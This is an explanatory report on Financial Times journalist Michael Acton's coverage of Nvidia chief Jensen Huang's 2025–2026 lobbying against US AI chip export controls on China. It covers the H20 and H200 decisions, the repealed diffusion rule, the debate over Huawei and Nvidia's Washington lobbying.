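# Michael Acton's reporting on Jensen Huang's lobbying over US chip export controls

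## Michael Acton, the Financial Times and the rules on selling AI chips to China

Michael Acton covers Nvidia from San Francisco for the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper. Nvidia is the Californian company whose processors train and run most of the world's large AI models. Since 2022 the US government has used export controls, rules that forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a government licence for it, to limit which of those processors Nvidia may sell to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and its chief executive for most of the period covered here, spent much of 2025 trying to loosen the limits, in speeches and in private meetings with President Donald Trump. Acton was one of several FT reporters who followed the effort.

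The effort changed US policy twice. In July 2025 Washington agreed to let China buy the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to the much stronger H200. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 and also left the board, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). The finance chief, Colette Kress, took over in the interim. AFP's *Public, personal and unprecedented* (2026) relayed media reports that Trump had invited himself onto a conference call of Nvidia's board to plead Huang's case.

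### Acton's beat and his articles

Acton spent three years in Brussels writing about big tech, Brexit and bailouts for MLex, a news service that follows regulators and antitrust cases. Before joining MLex, he was a policy analyst at the consultancy Inline Policy, a trainee at the French National Assembly and the FT's Nico Colchester fellow, reporting on EU politics, according to Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. He moved to San Francisco for MLex in 2020. The FT hired him in November 2023, at first to cover Apple (Roush, 2023, *FT hires Acton to cover Apple*).

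Acton has a byline on three FT articles that bear on Huang's campaign. The earliest, from October 2025, covers Nvidia becoming the first company with a market value of $5tn. Nvidia reached that value on 29 October, the day after Huang told a conference in Washington that the company had about $500bn of orders for its newest chips. Trump was then in Asia, about to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, and had said he would talk to Xi about Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that follows the H200. Some investors took this as a hint that China might get the chips. After the meeting, Trump said Blackwell had not come up.

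China supplied 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and by October 2025 Huang was putting the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market at zero. Nvidia evidently did not need China to become the most valuable company in the world, so it is hard to argue that the controls were crippling it at the time. This does not affect Huang's main argument, which was about whose chips the world's developers would build on in ten years.

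The December 2025 article, which Acton wrote with Joe Miller and Demetri Sevastopulo, describes how Huang won Trump over. The February 2026 article is about H200 licences that had stalled in Washington.

Other FT reporters wrote much of the paper's best-known coverage of this subject. Wu and Olcott (2025), in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, traced the black market. Wu, Leng and Bradshaw (2025), in *China blocks sale of Nvidia AI chips*, found that Beijing's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had tailored for China. The May 2025 article in which Huang called the export controls "a failure" is listed under Eleanor Olcott's name. None of these articles is Acton's, though readers who know him as "the FT's Nvidia reporter" might easily credit him with them.

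### Why Washington controls AI chips

The processors that train a chatbot can also simulate a nuclear explosion, sort surveillance footage or help design a missile. According to Fortune (2025), Washington has for years justified its limits on advanced technology by the worry that China would put civilian know-how to military use. The arrival of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025 sharpened the concern about AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Its reach extends beyond goods shipped from the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's main AI chips, but BIS claims authority over them because US technology goes into designing and making them.

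Until 2022, US policy was generally to let China buy good chips as long as the US stayed a couple of generations ahead. The Biden administration decided instead to hold China at a fixed level of computing power while the rest of the world advanced, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made this a rule on 7 October 2022.

The 2022 rule required a licence for an AI chip only if the chip met two thresholds, one for computing power and one for how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Data exchange matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once. The rule also restricted the sale of chipmaking machines, to stop Chinese factories from making replacements.

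The measure of calculation is simple arithmetic:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers involved

The limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100, its main AI chip at the time, scored 4,992 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the second limit, so it needed a licence. Nvidia then cut the exchange speed to 400 gigabytes per second, kept the calculating power the same and legally sold the modified chip in China as the A800. Chinese laboratories could still buy nearly the same chip.

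BIS closed the gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped the test of exchange speed, so a processing performance score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also added a second measure, performance density, to stop buyers from assembling the same power out of many small chips. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Chips scoring below 4,800 still fell under the rule if they had a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

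Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 148 by 16 gives 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Dividing that by the chip's 814 square millimetres of silicon gives a density of about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. City AM's *Nvidia and AMD to pay US 15 per cent cut on China* describes the H20 and a rival AMD chip, the MI308, as products that the two companies developed for China because of the 2023 controls, and the H20's figures support that description.

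People disagree about whether Nvidia was evading the export rules or obeying them when it redesigned its chips after each new one. The company complied with the text each time, but officials who wanted to stop China from advancing saw it design up to the limit of every rule they published. That history explains some of the suspicion Huang met in Washington in 2025. The consultancy Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* treats October 2022 as the real break in US policy, and the later decision to license the H20 as an attempt to return to the policy before it.

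### How a licence works

An export licence is permission from the Commerce Department for a controlled sale. The exporter first checks its product against the government's control list, then checks the destination and the buyer. Since October 2023, the licence requirement has depended on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the product is going, so an exporter needs a licence to supply a Beijing company's data centre in Malaysia, just as it does for one in Beijing.

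If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS and names the customer, the quantity, the value and the intended use. BIS passes the application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend approval, denial or conditions. If they disagree, the dispute goes through a series of committees and, in principle, as far as the president. A 1995 executive order sets a 90-day limit for the whole process, but the count pauses whenever officials ask for more information, so cases can take much longer.

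The chance of getting a licence depends heavily on the standard that officials apply. Under the 2022 rule, advanced chips for China faced a presumption of denial, which made applying close to pointless. A "case-by-case" standard leaves the decision to officials' judgement, which opens it to political influence. Officials may also attach conditions to a licence, such as inspections or limits on who may use the chips. Even with a licence, a sale requires the seller to accept any conditions and the buyer, or the buyer's government, to want the chips.

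BIS can also act without publishing a rule, by telling a single company in a letter that a certain product now needs a licence. It did this with Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. The chip met every published limit, but the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence anyway, and sales to China stopped. An administration can lift such a requirement just as quickly, without a vote in Congress or a period of public comment. That made lobbying unusually worthwhile for a chief executive with access to the president.

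The system focused on shipments, which left a large gap. For years, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent time on the same chip in a data centre abroad. *No Leather Jacket Required* (Patience, 2026) notes that Washington did not issue a rule restricting such rentals until 16 November 2026, four days after Huang's resignation. The other gap is diversion, in which legally sold chips are passed on to a buyer or country not allowed to have them.

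### The H20, the H200 and Blackwell

Much of the argument over Huang's lobbying depends on how far apart three products are. The B200 stands here for the Blackwell generation.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Total processing performance | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 trillion | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB per second |
| H200 | 989 trillion | about 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB per second |
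| B200 | about 2,250 trillion | about 36,000 | up to 192 GB | 8 TB per second |

The H200 has nearly seven times the raw computing power of the H20 and more than three times the 2023 limit. The B200 is a little over twice as powerful as the H200. Trump's December 2025 decision to allow the H200 was therefore a proportionally larger step up from the H20 than allowing the B200 would have been from the H200.

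The H20 compares better in the memory columns. Training a model depends mostly on calculation, which the H20 does poorly. When a finished model writes an answer, however, the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's stored numbers from memory, so memory speed determines how fast it can write. The H20's memory speed is within a fifth of the H200's and higher than that of the H100, which the 2023 rule barred from China as too powerful. Huang's critics could therefore truthfully call the H20 a very good chip for running AI, even though its weakness in calculation meant he could also truthfully call it far inferior to his best products.

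"Blackwell" covers gaming cards as well as the large processors in data centres. When Trump left Blackwell out of the December approval, he was withholding the data-centre chips. Nvidia had already introduced a Blackwell gaming card for China, the RTX 5090D V2, in August 2025, within the US limits. According to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*, Chinese AI buyers had been using the card as a substitute while they could not get the H200.

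### How reporters find out

Federal law lets BIS keep licence applications confidential, and it generally does. No public register shows what Nvidia has asked for, which department objected or what conditions a licence carries. Most of what the public knows about individual decisions comes from companies that choose to disclose them, officials who announce them, or people who talk to reporters anonymously.

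In August 2025 the FT broke the news that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China. Capital Brief's *Trump administration to take 15% of Nvidia and AMD China chip revenues* reports that the FT relied on unnamed sources, including a US official. AP's *Nvidia, AMD to pay 15% of China chip sale revenue* (2025) then confirmed the terms through an official who also insisted on anonymity. This confirmation may be weaker evidence than it looks, since both outlets could have spoken to the same official. Trump resolved the doubt within hours by discussing the deal in front of reporters on 11 August.

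In the Financial Times' December 2025 article, "a person familiar with the company's strategy" explains Trump's fondness for Huang by saying "I think game recognises game". A Chinese website reprinted the article in two languages as *‘惺惺相惜’*, a phrase for the regard that equals have for each other. The unnamed source could be an employee, a lobbyist, an investor or a friend. The remark flatters both men and is good evidence of how somebody near Nvidia wanted the relationship to look. But it is a judgement, which is harder to check than a factual claim, and no later event could prove it right or wrong.

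The FT's reporting is firmer where documents support it. In May 2026, the paper reported that Beijing had banned the RTX 5090D V2 during a visit by Trump and Huang. It had seen a copy of the customs list and cited two people with knowledge of the matter, according to the version republished by Ars Technica, *China banned RTX 5090D V2 while Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was visiting* (2026). For the smuggling investigation, Wu and Olcott drew on company filings, dozens of sales contracts and accounts from people with direct knowledge of the deals.

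Acton also uses what executives say in public. Huang was by far Nvidia's most important public voice, and Mills (2026), in *Jensen Huang, an architect of the AI boom, resigns as Nvidia CEO*, thought it impossible to overstate how critical he was to the company. In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it would invest $5bn in the chipmaker Intel, a few weeks after the US government had taken a stake in Intel. On the call about the deal, Acton asked what involvement the Trump administration had had. Huang replied that it "had no involvement in the partnership at all", according to Sean Hollister's report for The Verge. Huang added that he had spoken that day to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department also decides on Nvidia's export licences. Because Huang answered on the record, reporters can quote him by name, and he has something to lose if the answer proves false. But he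 is still an interested party, as is Nvidia's press office, which sends statements to reporters before publication. Securities filings deserve more trust, because investors can sue over a misleading one.

Readers can tell little from the shared byline about who reported which part of the December article. Acton covers Nvidia from California and Sevastopulo is the FT's US-China correspondent in Washington, so Acton may have reported the Nvidia side and his colleagues the White House side, but this is a guess. Reporters share sources, editors rewrite, and any of the three could have spoken to the person who said that game recognises game. Readers also can't tell from the articles what Acton thinks of export controls, because FT house style keeps reporters' own views out of news stories. A sentence in which Huang calls the controls a mistake is evidence only of Huang's opinion.

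## The fight against the AI diffusion rule and the claim that controls help Huawei

Huang's first big fight of 2025 was over the AI diffusion rule, which mostly concerned countries other than China. The Biden administration issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. US chip controls had until then targeted China and a handful of other countries, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework* from CSIS, a Washington think tank, but the new rule covered the whole world.

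### What the rule would have done

BIS sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier held the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies could buy as many chips as they liked. The bottom tier held China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and the presumption of denial stayed in place for them. Goldman (2025) pointed out in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden’s last-minute export controls on AI chips* that the middle tier held every other country, including friendly ones such as Poland, Israel, Mexico and Switzerland.

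The rule capped each middle-tier country at a total processing performance of 790 million for 2025 to 2027. An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800, so the cap comes to 50,000 chips, the number the White House (2025) gave in its summary. BIS would presume approval up to the cap and refuse everything beyond it. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington.

The cap had large exceptions. A buyer could take about 1,700 chips a year without a licence, and those chips did not count towards the national total. A company that met US security standards could apply for up to 320,000 chips over two years. The 50,000 limit was tight for a country with no such company, since the largest AI data centre operating in late 2025 held the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s.

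The diffusion rule was meant to stop China from getting US technology through third countries, according to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025). BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply. The ban on selling advanced chips directly to China was more than two years old by then and did not depend on the new rule. Repealing the diffusion rule would therefore not let Nvidia sell any more chips to Chinese companies, though much of what Huang said that spring made the two policies sound like one.

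### The campaign, January to May 2025

Nvidia attacked the rule on the day it came out. In a statement on Nvidia's blog, Ned Finkle, the company's head of government affairs, called it a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret" and praised the first Trump administration for laying the foundation of America's success in AI. Goldman noted how unusual this was. Nvidia had mostly left politics to its trade associations and spent only $90,000 on lobbying in Washington in 2022.

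Finkle also wrote that the rule would control technology already found in gaming PCs. This was misleading, because the rule had an exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres, which let gaming cards go to most of the world without an individual licence. The complaint about America's competitiveness was more serious, and Huang took it up himself.

On 30 April, Huang went to Washington for the Hill and Valley Forum, a meeting of technology executives and legislators. He asked for a policy to speed up the spread of American AI, and told reporters that China was "not behind" and that the two countries were "very, very close", according to King and Hordern (2025), in *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports*. Around the same time he met the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He said that the US chip industry was already being pushed out of China, and that the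 diffusion rule would force it to retreat from the rest of the world too, leaving the market to Huawei. This is a coherent argument about third countries, but it relies on losses that the China ban had caused.

Also on 30 April, Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, supported the rule. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), it asked the government to keep the rule and tighten it. Anthropic wanted to lower the 1,700-chip allowance, worth roughly $40m per buyer, because smugglers could place repeated orders just below it. It also proposed giving BIS more money for enforcement and letting middle-tier countries with secure data centres buy more chips.

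Anthropic's post mentioned smugglers who had hidden processors in a false pregnancy bump and alongside live lobsters. Nvidia called these "tall tales" and accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators to win in AI (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*). Anthropic answered that national security was bigger than any one company's interest. Nvidia had disputed the weakest-sounding examples but did not address the claim that mattered, that documented cases involved hundreds of millions of dollars of chips. Later that year, the FT investigated the smuggling and put the trade at $1bn. Both companies had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that want them.

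BIS announced on 13 May, two days before the compliance date, that it would rescind the rule. FDD's *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025), from a think tank that is hawkish on China, conceded that the rule was too rigid for US allies but expected China to exploit the gaps left by its repeal. BIS had only promised not to enforce the rule, and did not formally remove most of it until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

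A week after the announcement, at the Computex trade show in Taipei, Huang called US export controls "a failure". The FT report listed under Eleanor Olcott's name presents this as an attack on the China policies of successive administrations, including the H20 ban that Trump's officials imposed in April. OODA Loop's *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang condemns US chip curbs on China* reproduces the opening of the FT report, in which Huang says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% four years earlier to 50%.

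Cherney and Lee (2025), in *Nvidia CEO praises Trump for scrapping AI export curbs*, wrote instead that Huang was criticizing the diffusion rule in the same remarks, and that the controls had cost American companies billions in lost sales. But nobody ever had to comply with the diffusion rule, so Nvidia can hardly have lost billions or half of its Chinese market because of it. The FT's version fits the facts better. The mistake was easy to make because Huang praised the repeal and condemned the China controls at the same event.

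Acton had no byline on any of this. His first article on the campaign appeared in October, five months after BIS gave up the rule. The FT was already following Huang's dealings with China. Quartz cites the paper as reporting that he went to Beijing in April and met senior officials and the founder of DeepSeek to discuss chips that would stay within US limits.

Trump's officials agreed with Huang about countries other than China. They dropped the caps, and in May Huang travelled with Trump to the Gulf, where Nvidia made deals to supply its best chips to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. But they did not yet agree with him about China, and kept the H20 ban. Along with the repeal, BIS published new limits on helping China train certain AI models, which the law firm Reed Smith told clients applied even to work on rented machines. The agreement about other countries later weakened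 too. The November 2026 rule that finally ended the diffusion rule also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion, though BIS exempted qualifying American-owned buyers.

### Does the ban help Huawei?

Huang's case against the China controls, put together from his remarks that spring, runs like this:

1. China has half of the world's AI researchers and will build advanced AI with or without American chips.
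2. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei and other local makers.
3. Those sales, and the state support that comes with them, pay for better Chinese chips.
4. Developers get used to the Chinese chips and stop writing for Nvidia's software, first in China and then elsewhere.
5. The controls therefore weaken the United States.

Huang's opponents accept much of what he says about researchers. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden and briefly at the State Department under Trump, made the most detailed case against him in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). He grants that China equals or surpasses the US in research talent, data, algorithms, applications and electricity, but not in computing power, which he therefore considers the one thing worth withholding.

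Some of the evidence for this comes from China. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, saying that the embargo on advanced chips is the company's main constraint. It also cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that since late 2021 the computing power behind American laboratories' models has grown about fivefold a year, and that behind Chinese laboratories' models about threefold. At those rates, the American figure would grow 125-fold in three years and the Chinese figure 27-fold. Epoch calls one of the underlying estimates speculative. China has clearly kept building AI, as Huang said it would, but apparently with much less computing power than it wanted.

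The claim that Chinese companies will buy local chips has good support. *The Nvidia way*, an article from December 2025, cites an estimate by the broker Bernstein that Chinese suppliers would take 60% of the country's $26bn of spending on AI chips that year. American firms had taken more than 80% a few years earlier. That earlier share is somewhat below Huang's 95%, but both accounts show the American share falling.

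A fall in Nvidia's share does not show that China has more computing power, though. Suppose that without controls Chinese companies would buy 950 units of computing power from Nvidia and 50 from local makers. Controls cut Nvidia's sales to 200, and the local makers quadruple theirs to 200. Nvidia's share has dropped from 95% to 50%, but China has 400 units instead of 1,000. Huang's figure fits this case as well as one in which Huawei had fully replaced the missing chips. If the shares measure spending, they are even weaker evidence, because a buyer short of chips may pay a high price for a weak one.

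The later fall to zero is worse evidence still, because by then Beijing was also keeping Nvidia out.

### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

The amount of computing power Huawei can actually supply would settle the matter. McGuire took the two companies' published plans and made two estimates of Huawei's production, one at the high end of public estimates and the other twice that.

| Year | Huawei, high-end public estimate | Huawei, doubled | Nvidia | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, doubled case |
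|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 chips | 800,000 | 4.5 million | about 5% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | about 4% |
| 2027 (forecast) | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | about 2% |

Huawei's share falls even as its production grows fivefold, because Nvidia's chips improve faster. McGuire estimated that the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025, and expected it to be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. According to Huawei's own plans, its 2026 chips would score lower than the Ascend 910C it was already selling, and none of its chips would beat the H200 until the end of 2027.

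The exact ratio depends on how the chips are scored. Anthropic's submission credits the 910C with 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 12,480. If a B200 scores about 36,000 and older chips make up a fifth of Nvidia's output, the doubled estimate for 2025 comes to roughly 7% of Nvidia's computing power. That ratio is more favorable to Huawei but doesn't change the conclusion. The production figures are less certain. The Commerce Department thought China would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and nobody outside Huawei knows how many of its chips contain silicon that TSMC illicitly made for it in Taiwan in 2023 and 2024.

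Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's worldwide output is also somewhat unfair, since China would never have bought all of Nvidia's chips. A better comparison is with what China might have bought. McGuire considers three million H200s in 2026, about 9% of Nvidia's computing power for that year. Their combined score would be about 47 billion. A million Huawei chips, even if all matched the 910C, would total about 12.5 billion. On these numbers, Huawei could replace about a quarter of the computing power that the controls kept from China.

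The best technical evidence for Huang's position is how Huawei's chips perform when wired together. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, against 72 in Nvidia's comparable system, and Anthropic concedes in its submission that Huawei's systems can nominally match or exceed Nvidia's. Huawei's systems need about twice the electricity for the same work, but that matters less in a country with plenty of power. So a Chinese laboratory with enough Ascend chips could do serious work on them. McGuire replies that there will be fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027 on the generous estimate, against almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia systems.

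Nvidia's lost sales can bring Huawei revenue, but that money may not buy what Huawei needs to catch up. Bernstein's estimate implies nearly $16bn of revenue for Chinese chipmakers in 2025, a substantial sum even beside the $76bn that China was expected to invest in its chip industry over 2025 and 2026. But US and allied controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, was stuck with a process that Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, was also in short supply. These controls cover machines and components, and lifting the ban on finished Nvidia chips would leave them in place. Huang's point that the ban gave Chinese firms "the spirit, the energy and the government support" (quoted in Semafor's *Nvidia CEO says US chip export controls on China are a ‘failure’*, 2025) is harder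 to dismiss. A guaranteed home market lets engineers learn from every generation of chips, and forecasts that run to 2027 won't capture much of that.

Huang's strongest long-run argument is about software. Programmers write AI code with CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools, and a developer who has spent years on it has a good reason to keep buying Nvidia chips. Anthropic's submission cites a reported DeepSeek assessment that Chinese alternatives were years away, but it also concedes that America's software advantage is less durable than its lead in chips. If Chinese developers have to use Huawei's tools, those tools will get better. There is little sign so far that the rest of the world is adopting them. McGuire knew of no Chinese company that owned and ran a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. That also weakens Huang's warning to Congress in April 2025 about Huawei's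 rapid expansion in third countries.

Whether all this weakens the United States depends on how one weighs China's current chip shortage against a stronger Chinese industry in the 2030s. Huang's remedy also works only if Beijing cooperates. McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a ploy to get better chips. But Beijing banned the RTX 5090D V2 gaming card months after Trump approved the H200. It may have been holding out for Blackwell. If it was protecting Huawei instead, Chinese developers would have moved away from Nvidia whatever Washington allowed.

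## How Huang won Trump's approval for the H20 and the H200

BIS kept the H20 ban when it dropped the diffusion rule, but by the end of 2025 Trump had approved both the H20 and the H200 for China. In the Financial Times that December, Miller, Sevastopulo and Acton gave Huang most of the credit for the change, calling the H200 decision "largely brokered" by him.

Much of the evidence in Acton's reporting concerns how often Huang saw Trump and who gave him access. It is harder to show that Huang changed Trump's decisions, because he was one of several people urging Trump to allow chip sales to China, and Beijing had its own ways of applying pressure.

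### How Huang got to Trump

A person familiar with Nvidia's strategy told the FT that after the 2024 election Huang questioned the "value proposition" of courting Trump, because he remembered how quickly Trump changed his mind in his first term. Others told the paper that Huang was only working out how best to explain the AI industry to the new administration. When Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos attended the inauguration in January 2025, Huang was in Taiwan, celebrating the Lunar New Year with employees. Trump received him at the White House on 31 January, according to *Nvidia CEO Huang meets Trump at White House on Friday* (Lai, Hawkins and Wingrove, 2025).

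Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who also oversaw Nvidia's licences, arranged the early access. Huang told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Lutnick had called him a "national treasure" and invited him to ring whenever he needed the president. The story flatters Huang, but his later testimony to Congress supports its main point. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* that Huang, under oath in December 2026, named Trump and Lutnick as his two primary contacts in the administration.

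Dou and Zakrzewski, in *With Trump's favour, Nvidia becomes first $5 trillion company in history*, call Huang an unlikely person for Trump to listen to, since he praised immigration and wanted to export more to China during a trade war. Trump said in July 2025 that he had once thought of breaking up Nvidia. Mukherjee (2025), in *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump*, treats the abandoned idea as a sign of Huang's growing influence. But Nolan (2025), in *Trump says he wanted to break up Nvidia*, reports that Trump changed his mind after learning about the company's market dominance as well as about Huang. Trump also told the story at an AI summit where Huang was a guest of honour, so it shows little more than that he liked Huang by then.

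### The H20 ban and its reversal

In early April 2025 Huang attended a $1m-a-seat dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and talked to Trump on the sidelines. The chip industry was expecting new limits on the H20. On 9 April, Feng and Allyn (2025) reported in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* that the administration had dropped the plan. The New Republic's *Trump’s New Best Bud Is Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* concludes that whatever Huang told Trump "must have worked".

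If the dinner helped Nvidia at all, it did not help for long. Nvidia later disclosed that the government had told it on 9 April that H20 sales to China needed a licence. On 14 April officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The FT correctly says that the administration softened its stance in the months after the dinner, but a reader could easily miss that the licence requirement came first.

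Nvidia also announced its American manufacturing plan on 14 April. The FT presents the plan as a response to Trump's wish for factories and describes a consortium that pledged to invest half a trillion dollars over four years. But Nvidia announced only that it planned to produce up to $500bn worth of AI equipment in the United States with TSMC, Foxconn and other partners, so the figure was the value of the equipment, not the cost of the factories. The pledge did not prevent restrictions on the H20 that week.

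Because of the ban, Nvidia took a $4.5bn charge for H20 stock and supply orders it could no longer use. It also could not ship $2.5bn of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in April, and expected to lose about $8bn in sales in the next quarter.

Huang then spent three months trying to reverse it, and during that time he went with Trump to the Gulf. According to S&P Global, by mid-July Nvidia was applying for H20 licences and the government had assured the company that it would get them. Huang also went with Trump to Britain in September, after the reversal.

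The New York Times published its own account that month, and OODA Loop's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China* reproduces the opening. The Times describes Huang as a "globe-trotting negotiator" who courted allies in the White House. The most important was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI. Sacks publicly made the same argument as Huang, that selling China a weaker Nvidia chip would stop Huawei from having the market to itself. The Times' emphasis on Sacks is compatible with the FT's on Lutnick, because Lutnick could get Huang a meeting and Sacks could repeat the case when Huang was not there. But if Sacks already believed it, Huang may have changed fewer minds than either account suggests.

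China's control over rare-earth magnets probably explains some of what the press credited to Huang's charm. Lutnick said in July that the H20 decision was part of a trade bargain over the magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed. On 2 July the Commerce Department had also lifted the licence requirement that BIS imposed in May on chip-design software going to China. Nvidia does not sell that software, and Huang had not campaigned for the change.

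John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on 18 July to object. Later that month, 20 national security specialists and former officials asked Lutnick to reverse the decision, among them Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They worried mainly about how well the H20 runs trained AI models. Nvidia replied that the chip would not improve anyone's military capabilities and would help America win over the world's developers. It did not address the objection that a chip good at running chatbots is also good at running military software.

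### What Washington charged and what Beijing did

BIS did not issue any licences immediately after the July assurance. Huang met Trump at the White House on 6 August, and within two days BIS had begun to issue them. Of all Huang's meetings in 2025, this one is the most likely to have made a difference. The government had already agreed to the sales and only the licences were outstanding, so Trump's intervention could have been enough.

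The 15% revenue share became public that weekend, and Trump said he had asked for 20% before Huang bargained him down. The arrangement was legally awkward, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. It was also hard to defend as security policy, because a payment to the Treasury would not reduce any danger the H20 posed in Chinese hands, and if it posed none, the government had no good reason to ban it in April. Several weeks later, Nvidia told investors that the government had still not published a rule requiring the payment.

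Nvidia ended up selling few H20s, so there was little revenue for Washington to take a share of. Beijing's internet regulator summoned the company on 31 July over alleged security risks in the chip, and Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Lutnick may have made this worse. He had said on television that Washington wanted to sell China just enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and the FT reported in August that Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting. Nvidia sold about $50m of H20s in the quarter to October, and a 15% share of that would have been $7.5m.

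Albergotti (2025) reports in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* that some people in the White House saw the failed H20 sales as a win for Nvidia's Chinese competitors and "went back to the drawing board". Beijing's refusal of the H20 therefore helped Huang's case for selling a better chip more than its acceptance would have.

### The ballroom

In October 2025 Nvidia gave money for the ballroom Trump was building at the White House. The FT mentioned the gift in one sentence and did not give the amount. Huang told reporters at the time that he was delighted to contribute "in a small way", according to Quartz.

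Nvidia gave $25m for Trump's ballroom. Huang said under oath that someone from the White House contacted his staff and told them what other donors had given, and that Nvidia's board chose the top tier, according to Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026). Nvidia asked for anonymity, and the White House left the company off the list of 37 donors published in November. Huang said that Trump had not made the request himself and that, as far as he knew, neither had Lutnick.

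Huang testified that there was "no relationship" between the gift and the H200 decision, and Nvidia said its support was independent of any business interests. But the timing is uncomfortable, because on 31 October Huang told reporters that Trump would decide whether China could have Blackwell chips. He therefore knew that Trump, whose ballroom he was helping to pay for, controlled access to Nvidia's largest lost market.

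But this is weak evidence that Nvidia bought the approval. A leaked spreadsheet lists 67 ballroom donations totalling $333m, an average of about $5m, and most of the donors were not waiting for a chip licence. Trump also already had the $25m, or a promise of it, when he opened the H200 bargaining by asking for half of Nvidia's revenue from the sales. Nvidia may simply have thought it unwise to refuse to donate, which would still be a good reason for officials not to ask.

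### Tim Teter's lobbying operation

Huang had help from Nvidia's growing lobbying operation in Washington. The FT calls that operation "threadbare" until recently, and the lobbying figures support this. In the first quarter of 2024 Nvidia paid two outside firms $80,000 each. A year later it spent nearly $1m in a quarter, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*, and Legis1 puts its spending in the third quarter of 2025 at $1.9m.

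Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, led the work in Congress. Cryptopolitan's *Jensen Huang’s charm offensive won Nvidia a close friend in Donald Trump*, a retelling of the FT article, quotes a senior lobbyist who remembered Nvidia as "a one-person shop that didn't lobby". Nvidia hired a Republican lobbyist who had once worked for Ivanka Trump, and had its staff in China research local chipmakers so that Teter's team could give legislators figures about Huawei. Nvidia had an easier time than companies such as OpenAI because legislators did not expect a hardware maker to answer for lost jobs or children's mental health.

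Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, oversaw its legal, lobbying and compliance operations (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny*, 2026). Huang told Congress that Teter ran export compliance, customer checks and dealings with government agencies, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (2026). Many companies give their top lawyer all of these duties, but it meant that the executive who decided how cautiously to read a rule was also asking the government to relax it.

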